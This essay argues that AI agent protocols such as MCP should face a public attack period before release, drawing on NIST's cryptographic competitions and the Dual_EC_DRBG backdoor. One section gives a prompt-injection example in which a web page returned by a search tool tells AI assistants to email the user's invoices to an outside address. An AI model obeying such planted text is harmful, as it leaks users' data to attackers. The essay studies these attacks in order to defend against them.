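# Open public attack phases before the release of AI agent protocols and tools: what cryptographic standardization, smart-contract audits and AI red-teaming show

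## AI agent infrastructure and how it is released today

A public attack phase is a fixed period in which anyone may attack a published design before its release or adoption. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has used such phases to choose cryptographic standards since the late 1990s, beginning with AES, the cipher that now encrypts much web traffic and stored data. AI agent infrastructure consists of the protocols, software libraries, tool servers and registries that connect AI agents to tools, data and one another. Its makers mostly release it first, and most attacks come after other people have built on it.

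The proposal is for agent infrastructure to follow the order used in cryptography, with public attack before release. Maintainers would publish a frozen version of a protocol or tool with exact claims about what an attacker cannot do, give anyone a set period to try to refute those claims, and then decide on release based on what the attackers found.

Cryptography alone cannot show whether a public attack phase would work for AI agents, because a cipher is much smaller and simpler than an agent with access to someone's email. Smart contracts and AI red-teaming offer closer comparisons. Developers of smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, pay outsiders to attack their code before launch. AI companies run red-teaming exercises, where invited groups or groups open to anyone attack a model or an agent to find harmful behaviour.

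### From a user's request to a tool and back

An AI agent is an application that uses a language model to choose each action and then carries it out. The model only produces text, but it can affect the world because the application treats some of that text as tool calls, each giving a tool's name and the arguments to run it with. A tool can do almost anything software can do, such as search a database, send an email or delete a file. A tool server is a program that offers tools, and it may run on the user's machine or be reached over the internet. The client is the part of the user's application that communicates with the server.

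The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most prominent set of rules for this traffic, illustrated their 2026 release candidate with a tool named `search` and a query about otters. A full trip runs roughly like this:

1. The client asks the server what tools it has. The server replies with each tool's name, a description in plain English and a list of the arguments it takes. The client puts all of this where the model can read it.
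2. The user asks for something about otters. The model, having the descriptions in front of it, writes a tool call: `search`, with the query set to "otters".
3. The client wraps the call in a message and sends it to the server. The message carries the protocol version, the tool's name, the arguments and the client's identity.
4. The server runs the search and returns the result. Some tools need something from the user first, for instance a yes to "Delete 3 files?". In that case the server returns the question, the client collects the answer, and the client sends the original call again with the answer attached.
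5. The client adds the result to the text the model is reading. The model then writes a reply for the user or makes another call.

A client and a server whose developers have never met can work together only if both follow the same rules. A protocol specification sets out those rules: which messages exist, what fields they contain, and what each side has to do on receiving one. It is mostly prose, with words such as MUST and SHOULD in capitals to separate requirements from recommendations. Few developers work directly from the specification. Instead, they install a software development kit (SDK), a library for one programming language that builds and reads the messages for them. To find servers, they can use a registry, which is a catalogue of servers. Any MCP client can read the official MCP registry directly or through third-party aggregators, according to Model Context Protocol's *Update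 on the Next MCP Protocol Release*.

How far a flaw spreads depends on where it is. A flaw in one server's code endangers that server's users, while a flaw in a popular SDK affects everything built with it. Both are implementation flaws, which can be fixed by patching the code. A specification flaw is in the written rules, so every implementation that follows them has the same flaw.

### MCP and A2A

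David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers began work on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in the summer of 2024, and the AI company Anthropic released it as open source on 25 November that year. Two years later, its SDKs had passed 5 billion downloads, more than 4.5 billion of them in the last twelve months, according to the project's anniversary post as reprinted in Releasebot's *Model Context Protocol Release Notes* (2026). Downloads overstate the number of users because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly, but MCP is still widely used. The same post describes servers for video editors, industrial robots and an electron microscope at Berkeley Lab.

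Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025. A2A connects agents to one another, whereas MCP connects an agent to tools. An agent publishes a description of what it can do, and another agent finds the description, sends the first agent a task and receives the results. An agent may use both protocols, accepting a task through A2A and completing it with MCP tools.

Google transferred A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, in June 2025. Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation, at the end of that year, according to Model Context Protocol's *21 posts tagged mcp*. The transfer put MCP under vendor-neutral stewardship, but its maintainers continued to steer the protocol as before and decide when and how to release it.

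### Why tool output is different from ordinary data

Most software keeps its instructions in code, separate from the data it processes, so if a search result contains the words "delete all files", the program only displays them. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results as a single sequence of text, and training has taught it, imperfectly, which parts to act on. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by placing text in something the agent will read so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

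Suppose one of the web pages about otters ends with an instruction for AI assistants to find the user's latest invoices and email them to a certain address. The search server returns the page, and the client passes it to the model. If the user has also connected a mail tool and the model follows the instruction, step 5 above becomes a second round of tool calls that sends the invoices to that address. Every message is valid under the protocol, and the search and mail tools are each harmless alone. Harm that arises only from combining components that are each sound alone is a composition failure, and it makes "secure" much harder to define for an agent protocol than for a cipher. The model may also follow the instruction on one run and ignore it on the next.

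Design choices in the protocol can change how much information passes through the model. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) dropped the session, a kind of shared memory that client and server kept for the length of a connection. A server that needs to remember a shopping basket now gives the model an identifier, which the model passes back on later calls. The MCP maintainers favour this partly because the model can see the identifier and reason about it. But injected text might cause the model to pass the wrong one. The damage would then depend on whether the server checks that the identifier belongs to the caller, and an attacker would test that early.

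### How a change gets into MCP

MCP versions are named by date. The current version, 2026-07-28, is the fifth, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). It is also the largest revision since the launch, so it is a fair test of what the project does before a release.

Anyone can propose a change to MCP through a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), a design document with a fixed template. Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced SEPs in July 2025 as the main way to propose changes. Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a proposal needs a sponsor (a working group, under rules newer than the July release) and a prototype that reviewers can run. The Core Maintainers, a small group that meets every two weeks, then accept the proposal, reject it or send it back. They judge it on the prototype, the benefit to MCP users, community support and fit with the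 project's plans.

The template has a section on security implications, which authors must fill in even when they believe there are none. However, resistance to attack is not among the listed criteria for acceptance, and the procedure does not ensure that any reviewer thinks like an attacker, though some surely do.

An accepted proposal becomes final once its text, a reference implementation and, since a rule change in 2026, a conformance test are complete. A conformance test is a program that checks whether an implementation does what the specification requires. Each proposal that changes visible behaviour needs a test scenario and a file that maps every MUST and SHOULD to a check or to a documented reason for not testing it. The reference implementation must then pass the test. Proposals that were already final when the rule changed did not need new tests. The Model Context Protocol maintainers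 state in the rule that it requires no security coverage beyond the proposal's own requirements.

That limit matters because a conformance test cannot catch a flaw in the specification itself. The July revision addresses one such flaw. Before an MCP client can use a protected server, it gets permission from an authorization server, which checks who the user is and issues credentials. One client may deal with many authorization servers. In a mix-up attack, a malicious one tricks the client into handing over a code that an honest one issued. The July version requires clients to check the issuer's name, where the response includes one, before they redeem the code. The previous version had no such rule, so a client could follow it fully and still lack the check. The protection is still incomplete because, under Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), authorization servers SHOULD send the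 name but are not required to. The maintainers plan to have clients reject responses without it only in a future version.

### The ten-week window of 2026

The Model Context Protocol maintainers locked the release candidate on 21 May 2026 and set publication for 28 July. Their candidate post described the ten weeks between as time for SDK maintainers and client developers "to validate the changes against real workloads". They expected the top tier of official SDKs to support the new version before the window closed. They directed anyone who found a problem to open an issue in the specification's repository or ask in the project's chat channels.

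This review period was serious and much longer than before. For the November 2025 revision, the maintainers had planned 14 days, but the candidate slipped from 11 to 14 November while the release date stayed the same, which left 11 days. (The notices appear alongside Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *The New MCP Roadmap*.) The 2026 text was public throughout, so outsiders could attack it, but the post contains no invitation to do so. It includes no list of security claims to refute, no reward, no private route for reporting a vulnerability and no commitment to delay the release if someone found a serious one. It addresses people whose software had to work on 28 July, and they had good reason to spend the time on migration.

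The final release post from Model Context Protocol (2026) lists four items under authorization, but none is clearly a security fix that came out of the window. Three of them, including the issuer check, were already in the candidate post in May, and the official Model Context Protocol list of proposals dates the issuer check to 25 March. The fourth, which is new to the final post, deprecates Dynamic Client Registration, a mechanism by which a client signs itself up with an authorization server it has not dealt with before. The maintainers may have decided on this during the window, or earlier and left it out of the May announcement, but no one presented it as a fix for a discovered flaw. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, a migration guide that the Agentic AI Foundation published a week before the release, already listed the deprecation as proposed and attributed it to a conflict with the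 move towards centrally managed company logins.

The final post thanks contributors and partners for testing the specification, and mentions early feedback that made migration to the new SDKs easier. It does not mention any vulnerability found between May and July. The changelog is little help because it compares the new version with the November 2025 version, not with the release candidate. There is no public evidence that anyone found a security flaw during the window. I would not conclude much from that either way, because the maintainers had neither asked for attacks nor promised to publish the results of any.

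GitHub (2026) announced on 23 July, five days before the specification was published, that its own Model Context Protocol (MCP) server supported the new version, and several cloud providers offered it on the day of release. After release, a design mistake is hard to reverse, because the MCP lifecycle policy keeps a feature in the specification for at least twelve months after the maintainers deprecate it. They can shorten that period for an active security risk, meaning a flaw that cannot be mitigated in place and has either a published advisory or documented exploitation.

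There is still a decent argument for releasing early. MCP's designers have learned much of what it should do by watching people use it, whereas a cipher's designers know its requirements from the start. The maintainers added experimental support for long-running tasks in the November 2025 version, then redesigned it and moved it out of the core in response to production use. The anniversary post that Releasebot reprinted credits "thousands of developers and teams" who "stress-tested MCP in production". An attack phase before anyone had used the feature would have examined a design that was later replaced. The argument is weaker for parts such as authorization, where the goal is clear in advance and the July changes mostly bring MCP closer to existing standards.

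On 11 November 2026, the Model Context Protocol project announced a new calendar of two releases a year, starting on 30 March 2027. A soft freeze begins two and a half months before each release, after which the maintainers accept only fixes and clarifications to proposals already in. Test versions of the main SDKs follow a month later. In the last month, only critical security fixes and repairs to release-blocking defects can go in, and each needs a full vote of the Core Maintainers. The calendar provides the stable public text and the process for late repairs that an attack phase would need, but it does not include a call for attackers.

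Security has meanwhile moved up the project's agenda. The Model Context Protocol maintainers listed four priority areas in their March 2026 roadmap. None had security in its name, although the one on enterprise readiness included audit trails and company logins. The 16 November roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026) makes agent identity and security one of five priority areas. It acknowledges that MCP authorization assumes a person at a browser, while the caller is increasingly an agent acting for someone who is absent.

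### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST, which ran the cryptographic competitions, is also working on AI agents. On 17 February 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an initiative covering industry-led standards, community-led open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* asked the public for written responses to a request for information on agent security by 9 March and written comments on a concept paper about agent identity and authorization by 2 April. Listening sessions on obstacles to adoption in particular sectors were to start in April.

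The concept paper was the initiative's only substantive document at launch, with research and guidelines to follow "in the months ahead". NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) says NIST will also produce voluntary guidelines and develop security evaluations to inform protocol design. Those evaluations could come close to an attack phase, depending on who runs them and whether they happen before a protocol's release. The February plans specify neither. In them, NIST asks the public for comments, whereas in its cipher competitions it also asked the public to break the candidates.

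## How a cryptographic competition works, from call to standard

NIST opened its process to attackers after a secret design had gone badly. In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper Chip, an encryption device built around SKIPJACK, a classified cipher that the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed. Government agencies were to hold copies of the keys so that investigators with a court order could read the communications. Critics objected that nobody outside the government could check the cipher, so the government let five experts study it, and they reported no significant risk of a shortcut attack. Their report changed few minds, according to *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2021) by Miles Smid, who led the AES work at NIST.

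NIST asked for public comments on the Clipper scheme and received 2 in favour and 318 against (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022, *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*). It approved the scheme anyway in February 1994. Later that year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to use Clipper's encryption while leaving the government without usable keys. The flaw he found was in the protocol for handing over keys, whereas the five experts had reported on the cipher, which looked sound when the government published it in 1998.

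### Why designers publish everything

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. This is now known as Kerckhoffs's principle. A user can replace a leaked key in seconds, but replacing a leaked method means replacing every device that uses it, and a widely used method will leak eventually. Secrecy also keeps out people who might have found mistakes in the method. Kostyuk and Landau note that cryptographers call algorithms that outsiders cannot examine "snake oil".

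Publication also makes the results of a competition easier to interpret. Attackers who have the full specification can spend all their time looking for weaknesses, so their failure to find any is evidence of strength. If designers hid part of a cipher, NIST could not tell whether attackers failed because the cipher was strong or because they had not worked out what the hidden part did.

### From draft criteria to accepted candidates

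NIST settles the rules in public before anyone submits a design. On 2 January 1997 it published draft requirements for AES and asked for comments, and 73 people discussed them at a workshop in April. Participants wanted keys of 128 and 256 bits to be mandatory. Key length was sensitive because the existing standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES) of 1977, had a 56-bit key that critics had distrusted from the start. Smid considers it very significant that the length came from an open discussion and not from the government. But few academics attended the workshop, so NIST held its later meetings next to cryptography conferences they already went to.

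The formal call followed on 12 September 1997, with a deadline of 15 June 1998. NIST used the same order in its post-quantum project, a search for algorithms that would resist a quantum computer. It published draft requirements in August 2016 and the final call in December.

A submission has to give attackers what they need. NIST is now running a further competition for post-quantum digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2024), in *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes*, describe what each package had to contain:

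- a written specification
- a reference implementation and an optimized one, both in C
- known-answer tests, which are sample inputs with the correct outputs, so that others can check their own code
- a summary of the known attacks on the scheme, with an estimate of what each would cost
- speed estimates on a standard Intel machine
- statements about patents and other intellectual property

NIST also asks designers for a preliminary estimate of their scheme's strength, and it considers how clearly they document the scheme and how well they analyse it themselves.

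NIST then checks that each package is complete. It received 50 and accepted 40. It did not judge security at this stage, so it accepted complete packages even if an attack on them already existed. NIST therefore leaves it to the public rounds to eliminate weak designs, which is fair to newcomers but takes up some of the attackers' time.

### The claim that attackers try to refute

Attackers and designers need to agree in advance on what counts as a break. NIST defined this for its post-quantum project in *Security (Evaluation Criteria)*, part of the call. A general-purpose encryption scheme must reveal nothing about the contents of any other message to an attacker who can choose up to 2^64 encrypted messages (about 18 billion billion) and see them decrypted. A signature scheme must prevent an attacker who has collected signatures on up to 2^64 messages of their choice from forging one on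 a new message. NIST reserved the right to consider attacks that use more decryptions or signatures.

The definition must also specify how much computation an attack has to require, because anyone with unlimited computing power could try every key. NIST set five strength categories, each tied to an existing standard. In the lowest, any attack must need computing resources "comparable to or greater than" those for a key search on a cipher with a 128-bit key, such as AES-128. NIST estimated that this search would take 2^143 classical gates, where a gate is one elementary logical operation. A machine performing a billion billion of these operations a second would need about 350 million billion years.

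For a quantum computer, the estimate is 2^170 / MAXDEPTH gates, where MAXDEPTH is the longest sequence of operations the machine can run. The best quantum search method needs a long unbroken computation. If the machine can run only short ones, the attacker has to run many in parallel and loses much of the quantum speedup. NIST considered values of MAXDEPTH from 2^40, about what the designs then envisaged could run in a year, to 2^96. At 2^40, the estimate is 2^130 quantum gates. A candidate has to meet the minimum under every measure of an attack's resources that NIST considers relevant to practical security.

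With a threshold like this, an attacker can refute a security claim on paper. Suppose a team places its signature scheme in the lowest category and an outsider shows how to forge signatures with 2^120 classical gates. Nobody could run that attack, but it disproves the claim, and anyone can check the arithmetic. NIST does not require designers to prove their claims. It considers proofs where they exist, but these usually rest on unproven assumptions.

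Organisers can choose the threshold badly. *Cryptographic competitions* (Bernstein, 2024), a sceptical survey of such contests, gives SHA-3 as an example. This was NIST's competition for a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. NIST required that finding an input to match a given fingerprint take up to 2^512 work. Bernstein calls that level useless and blames it for making SHA-3 larger and slower than necessary, which may push developers towards something weaker.

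### Public attack, often by rivals

NIST puts the accepted packages online for anyone to download. Its page *Round 3 Additional Signatures* lists each signature candidate still in the running, with its specification, code and a link for official comments. NIST posts relevant comments in full and also forwards those from subscribers of pqc-forum, an open mailing list, to that list.

NIST also explicitly asks for attacks, which the MCP maintainers did not do in their 2026 window. Liu (2025) wrote to the list on NIST's behalf in December 2025, in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, to encourage attempts to break the schemes and find errors in their specifications and proofs. Liu explained that past attacks had helped NIST decide which schemes to choose and had exposed design mistakes in some that it later standardized.

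The AES team had no money for outside research. NIST offered the winning designers the honour of a government standard and the attackers good subjects for papers and dissertations. Smid recalls that nobody knew whether this would be enough.

Rivalry between designers helped expose weak candidates, because NIST hoped to select a single cipher and each candidate eliminated improved the chances of the others. The competing designers were also among the people best able to find an attack. Deutsche Telekom presented its candidate, MAGENTA, at the first AES conference in August 1998, and it almost immediately lost any chance of being selected. Kostyuk and Landau cite the paper describing the attack on MAGENTA. Four of its six authors (Eli Biham, Niels Ferguson, Lars Knudsen and Bruce Schneier) belonged to the teams behind two rival candidates, Serpent and Twofish.

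Rivals also have a reason to exaggerate a design's weaknesses. Exaggeration does little harm when a rival presents a worked-out attack, because anyone with the specification can check it. Vaguer warnings that a design has a dangerous structure are harder to use. Bernstein thinks they deserve attention, since public attacks often begin with one, but points out that downgrading a candidate for every such warning would invite superficial claims from competitors.

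### Rounds, tweaks and written reasons

During the first AES round NIST allowed no changes, so everyone attacked the same version of each design. Between rounds, designers could submit small changes, called "tweaks", with a written explanation. Participants at the 1997 workshop had advised against allowing major redesigns. In the current signature competition, two teams went further and merged their schemes, MIRA and MiRitH, into one candidate. Tweaks can repair flaws but can also make earlier analysis out of date. Liu pointed out the schemes that had changed significantly during the second round.

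Attackers can make useful progress without breaking a whole cipher. A cipher like Rijndael, the eventual winner, scrambles data by repeating the same step many times, and researchers can publish attacks on versions with fewer repetitions. A cipher's security margin is the gap between the most repetitions anyone can attack and the number in the full cipher. NIST could therefore use this margin to compare candidates that nobody had broken.

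In March 1999, about 180 people met in Rome to discuss the fifteen AES candidates. Researchers had already claimed attacks on five of them. Attendees indicated on a form which candidates should go forward. Rijndael received 77 votes for and 1 against, while LOKI97 and FROG each received 1 for and 86 against. NIST treated the vote as unofficial, but the five candidates with the best scores became the finalists that August. NIST explained its choice in a status report, after receiving 28 papers of comments.

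Cutting the field also lets the few available experts concentrate on fewer designs. Even so, Bernstein reports that NESSIE, a European research project, judged the effort spent on the five finalists "very limited" compared with the 17 person-years that IBM had put into DES. At the last AES conference, in April 2000, a panel of the finalists' designers each named their favourite design other than their own. Four of the five chose Rijndael, on condition that its designers raise the number of repetitions to 18 or more. Vincent Rijmen, one of Rijndael's designers, saw no need for this. NIST did not change the number and announced Rijndael as the winner on 2 October 2000.

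The written reports show how much judgement goes into a selection. When NIST cut 40 signature schemes to 14 in 2024, it ranked security first, cost and performance second, and other characteristics such as flexibility and simplicity last. According to Alagic and colleagues, NIST considered attacks that refuted a candidate's claim, attacks that only cast doubt on its underlying assumptions, and the amount and maturity of the analysis each design had received. In a few cases uniqueness and elegance helped. Their report mainly explains why NIST kept the 14 schemes and does not justify each rejection in detail, so it is less useful for holding NIST to account than it could be.

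Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2026) cover the next cut, to nine, in NIST IR 8610. HAWK's designers have since withdrawn it, which leaves eight.

### The draft standard

Before the winning design becomes a standard, NIST publishes a draft for comment, which is the public's last chance to catch a flaw in the specification. NIST published the AES draft in February 2001 and took comments for 90 days, according to its *AES Development*. It published the final text on 26 November. Comments on the drafts of the first three post-quantum standards were due by 22 November 2023, according to Industrial Cyber's *NIST seeks comments on three draft FIPS documents covering post-quantum cryptography*. NIST published the final versions in August 2024. A fourth was still in draft two years later, according to Encryption Consulting (2026), a security consultancy.

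| Competition | Submissions due | Accepted | Candidates left after later rounds | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | June 1998 | 15 of 21 | 5 (August 1999) | Rijndael chosen October 2000, standard November 2001 | Smid; NIST |
| SHA-3 | October 2008 | 51 | 14 (July 2009), 5 (December 2010) | Keccak chosen October 2012, standard August 2015 | Bernstein; Smid |
| Post-quantum project | November 2017 | 69 of 82 | 26 (January 2019), 15 (July 2020) | 4 chosen July 2022, first 3 standards August 2024 | Industrial Cyber; Bernstein; Encryption Consulting |
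| Additional signatures | June 2023 | 40 of 50 | 14 (October 2024), 9 (May 2026) | Third round under way | Alagic and colleagues; NIST |

AES took just under five years from the first announcement to the standard. The additional signatures will take longer. In May 2026, NIST expected the third round alone to last about two years.

### Why the method works for ciphers

A cipher is small and its behavior is fixed. AES takes a key and a 128-bit block of data and returns another 128-bit block, and the same inputs always give the same output. Cryptographers have been wary of running competitions for anything much larger. When Bernstein and others were planning a competition that began in 2013, they considered secure sessions, meaning whole protected conversations between two computers. A secure session is closer to a cipher than MCP is, but Bernstein writes that the group worried the jump was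 too big and would need too much new analysis. They settled on authenticated encryption, a smaller component that keeps a message secret and reveals any tampering.

An attack is easy to act on when there are many candidates for one job. NIST could discard ten AES candidates and still have five left. The maintainers of a protocol with no competitor would have to repair it, delay it or release it with a known flaw, all of which are harder than dropping a candidate. They would also lack the rival designers who produced some of the best attacks.

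Candidates in a competition also have no users to protect. A cipher is much harder to remove once people depend on it, as the history of DES shows. NIST reviewed DES about every five years, and organizations that had installed it widely tended to support keeping it unless someone could point to a major weakness. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key in 56 hours. In 1999 NIST stopped supporting DES in its basic form for many uses, but allowed it in older systems until May 2005.

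The numerical claim may be the hardest feature to reproduce for agents. A cryptographer can count the gates in an attack and compare the total with a published minimum, but nobody has an equivalent count for the work needed to get a model to send someone's invoices to a stranger.

### Dual_EC_DRBG and the influence of sponsors

The process depends on the organizer acting on what outsiders find. NIST failed to do so with Dual_EC_DRBG, which it standardized without a competition. Dual_EC_DRBG was a generator that stretched a short random input into a long run of random-looking bits, which computers use to make unpredictable encryption keys. NSA had almost certainly built a back door into it.

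The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together. It keeps a secret number s. At each step it computes sQ, the point Q added to itself s times, and releases most of the result as output. It then uses sP to produce its next secret number. Computing s from the output is infeasible. But if whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ, they don't need s, because sP = d(sQ). They can guess the few missing bits of the output to recover sQ, multiply it by d and obtain the next secret number. They can then predict every later output, including the bits that become keys. There was strong reason to believe that NSA knew d.

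NSA first took the algorithm to ANSI, the US standards institute, and to its international counterpart, ISO. Few academic cryptographers saw it early, because ANSI's membership fees kept most universities out and ISO admitted only national standards bodies. The ANSI work then brought it to a NIST workshop in 2004. Outsiders still found problems. In March 2006, when the official comment period had closed but NIST was still editing the document, Kristian Gjøsteen sent NIST a paper showing that the algorithm's output was biased. A NIST researcher who asked how the points had been chosen was told that NSA had said not to discuss it. NSA told NIST that worried users could pick their own points, and pressed for approval because it had devices that already used the algorithm.

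NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG in 2006 as one of four generators in Special Publication 800-90. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson described a possible back door in it at a major cryptography conference in 2007, but NIST took no action until September 2013. It then advised against using the algorithm, within days of press reports based on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, and removed it in April 2014. By then, commercial products had already used the algorithm. Reuters reported that NSA had paid the company RSA Security $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in a widely used toolkit. According to Bloomberg, hackers linked to the Chinese government had changed the parameters in Juniper's network equipment in 2012 so that they could exploit the weakness themselves.

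Kostyuk and Landau trace the failure to NIST's trust in NSA. NIST looked for evidence that someone had corrupted the algorithm and found none, but it did not ask whether someone could have. Outsiders identified both the bias and the back door through public comment, but nothing obliged NIST to resolve their objections before approval or to withdraw the algorithm afterwards.

NIST's outside advisers reviewed the episode in 2014 and strongly encouraged open competitions where appropriate. They also wanted NIST to have enough expertise to assess NSA's advice and, if necessary, reject it. One adviser, the cryptographer Ronald Rivest, recommended putting all communication between the two agencies about standards in writing and on the public record. NIST had four cryptographers when it approved Dual_EC_DRBG and more than three times as many by 2019. It now accepts contributions to proposed standards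 only in writing, and it names NSA as the designer where NSA has helped.

A competition does not by itself keep out a sponsor's influence. DES came from a public call for proposals in 1973, but NIST's predecessor had no cryptographers and relied on NSA to judge the entries. According to an internal NSA history that Bernstein quotes, the agency pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. During the AES competition, NIST worried that NSA might report a classified weakness in a candidate, forcing NIST to drop it without telling anyone why. Smid writes that the two agencies discussed the problem but found no good solution, so NIST went ahead and hoped the problem would not arise, and it did not.

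## What the public attack phases caught and what they missed

In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) found that by 1 November 2023 attackers had broken 33 of the 69 submissions that NIST posted in 2017 for its post-quantum project. They broke 21 of these in the first round, which ended in January 2019, and 12 afterwards. A little over a year of public attack therefore caught 64% of the failures known after six years. That share will fall if attackers break more of the original designs.

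### How Bernstein counted

Bernstein counted a design as broken if published work showed that defeating its security claim was easier than searching for an AES-128 key, the minimum difficulty NIST had set for every candidate. He applied this test to the smallest version each team had proposed, in its original 2017 form, and ignored software errors. If the literature left it unclear whether an attack was easy enough, he counted the design as unbroken.

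Most of the early breaks were clear-cut. In 14 of the 21 cases, attackers demonstrated the attack instead of only estimating how much computation it would need. On 21 December 2017, weeks after the submission deadline, Lorenz Panny posted a few lines of Python that decrypted messages from a scheme called Guess Again without the key. *Some lessons learned from NIST PQC* (Schwabe, 2025) reproduces the script. Another team forged signatures for a scheme called WalnutDSA in under a second. The most doubtful case is EMBLEM, where Bernstein used a rough scaling argument to estimate that an attack would need at most 2^136 gates, below the threshold of 2^143. NIST's list of broken submissions left out EMBLEM and two others, and excluding them would reduce the first-round total to 18.

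| Group | Designs | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of round 1 | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Unbroken, and kept by NIST for round 2 | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Unbroken, but dropped by NIST | 20 | 2 | 10% |

NIST's list for round 2 had 26 names, but some were mergers, and Bernstein counted the original submissions behind them. The count leaves out Round5 and a revised Picnic, which were repaired as a result of the first round instead of being rejected. Their designers had already removed the parts that attackers broke.

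Bernstein compared these results with three optimistic guesses, which were that at least 90% of designs would be secure among all submissions, among those that survived a round of public review, and among those NIST then selected. All three guesses were wrong. A quarter of the designs that survived the first round, twelve in all, were broken later. The papers cited for ten of these breaks date from 2020, and those for the other two from 2022.

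The first-round rate was close to that of the AES competition, where 5 of the 15 candidates faced claimed attacks within months.

### Why NIST's selections did worse than the pool

NIST kept 10 of the 12 designs that were later broken, but only 18 of the 36 that were not. Bernstein calculated that picking 28 of the 48 at random would give a result this bad less than 1% of the time.

One explanation is that NIST may have given more weight to speed than its published criteria suggest, and fast designs may be weaker on average. Designers often gain speed by using smaller keys or more mathematical structure, and either can help an attacker. This explanation is hard to test because NIST did not give weights for the features it considered, or discuss the designs it dropped, in its report on the first round.

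The other explanation is that researchers have more reason to attack a design once NIST selects it, so the rejected designs may contain just as many flaws that nobody has looked for. NIST's selections could even have been safer than the rest. In Bernstein's example, if attackers broke six more of the 20 rejected designs and none of the selected ones, the failure rate for the whole pool would rise to 37.5%, above the 35.7% for NIST's selections.

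The evidence on the attention hypothesis is mixed. Three researchers who attacked a family of signature schemes gave examples of how much computation their attack would need against GeMSS, which NIST had kept, but not against Gui or DualModeMS, which it had dropped. However, the attack applied to all three. Several other rejected designs closely resemble selected ones, so work on a selected design also tests the similar rejected one.

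The comparison is also weaker than the one-in-a-hundred figure suggests, because the breaks were not independent. One paper broke four of the selected designs, which all relied on the same kind of error-correcting code, and another broke two closely related ones. If each attack counts once, six hit the selected group and one hit the rejected group. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. Bernstein acknowledges the correlation and warns against concluding that NIST tends to select designs that will later be broken. The safer conclusion is that the data show no sign that NIST's judgement added security beyond removing the designs that attackers had already broken.

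Bernstein is not a neutral observer. Schwabe lists him among the designers of SPHINCS+, one of the four winners, and he has long criticized NIST. But the study gives the attack behind every entry, so anyone can check the tallies.

The count probably understates the problem, because it omits undiscovered flaws and some known attacks. In April 2022 Sydney Antonov found an attack on versions of SPHINCS+ that use the hash function SHA-256. According to Schwabe, the attack required more computation than NIST's lowest security level but less than two of the higher levels that the designers had claimed. It refuted those two claims, but SPHINCS+ counts as unbroken because its smallest version survived. FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme with a reputation for caution, also counts as unbroken. Bernstein's blog post *Understanding lattice risks* (cr.yp.to, 2026) describes an attack, feasible today at large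 scale, that would decrypt one of every 2^40 messages sent to a FrodoKEM key. The designers renamed the affected version and published a revised one.

NIST's threshold may also have steered attackers away from quantum attacks. None of the breaks in the study came from one, even though the project was about resisting quantum computers. Breaking AES-128 takes roughly 2^128 operations on an ordinary computer or 2^64 on a quantum one. For almost every submission, the best known attacks were closer to the ordinary threshold, so improving ordinary attacks was the easier way to achieve a break. Bernstein cites one team that found a faster ordinary attack on lattices and noted that a quantum version could be faster still but would not invalidate anyone's claimed security level. A concrete analysis of the quantum version took years to appear.

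### Rainbow and SIKE

Two of the late breaks were much worse than a missed threshold. Rainbow, a signature scheme, had reached the third round when Ward Beullens published an attack in 2022 that recovered the secret key for its lowest security level in an average of 53 hours on a standard laptop. Bernstein notes that the parameters Beullens attacked appear to match the smallest ones in the original submission. If so, the weakness had been open to public attack for more than four years.

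SIKE let two parties agree on a secret key using hidden maps between elliptic curves. NIST moved it into a fourth round of study in July 2022, and a few weeks later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it. Their program recovered a key for the smallest version in about ten minutes on a single processor core. Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale independently found another fast attack, and later improvements cut the time to 11 seconds for a much larger version.

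Schwabe describes SIKE as fully broken without any "warning". The method behind it had survived for a decade, although capable people had tried to break it. During the competition, the SIKE team made its parameters smaller after a 2019 analysis of the computing resources the known attacks would really need. Public scrutiny had therefore increased confidence in SIKE before it was broken.

Neither scheme had become a standard. None of the four algorithms that NIST chose in July 2022 (Kyber, Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+) is among the 33 in Bernstein's count. That is encouraging, but any selection process that excludes broken designs starts with a perfect record, and it takes years of further attacks to find out how good the choice was. Since the count, researchers have published several faster attacks on lattices, the mathematical structures behind Kyber, Dilithium and Falcon. On the cr.yp.to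 blog, Bernstein lists papers from October 2025, December 2025 and February 2026. The claimed loss in each is only a few bits of security.

### HAWK

HAWK was a candidate in NIST's later competition for additional signature schemes. NIST advanced it to the third round on 14 May 2026, and its designers withdrew it eleven weeks later.

HAWK also uses a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The designers started with the simplest grid and disguised it with a secret matrix B. The public key is the matrix Q = B\*B, where B\* is B with its rows and columns swapped and each entry replaced by its complex conjugate. Q records lengths and angles in the disguised grid, but B is hard to work out from Q. An attacker who finds any matrix that produces the same Q can forge signatures.

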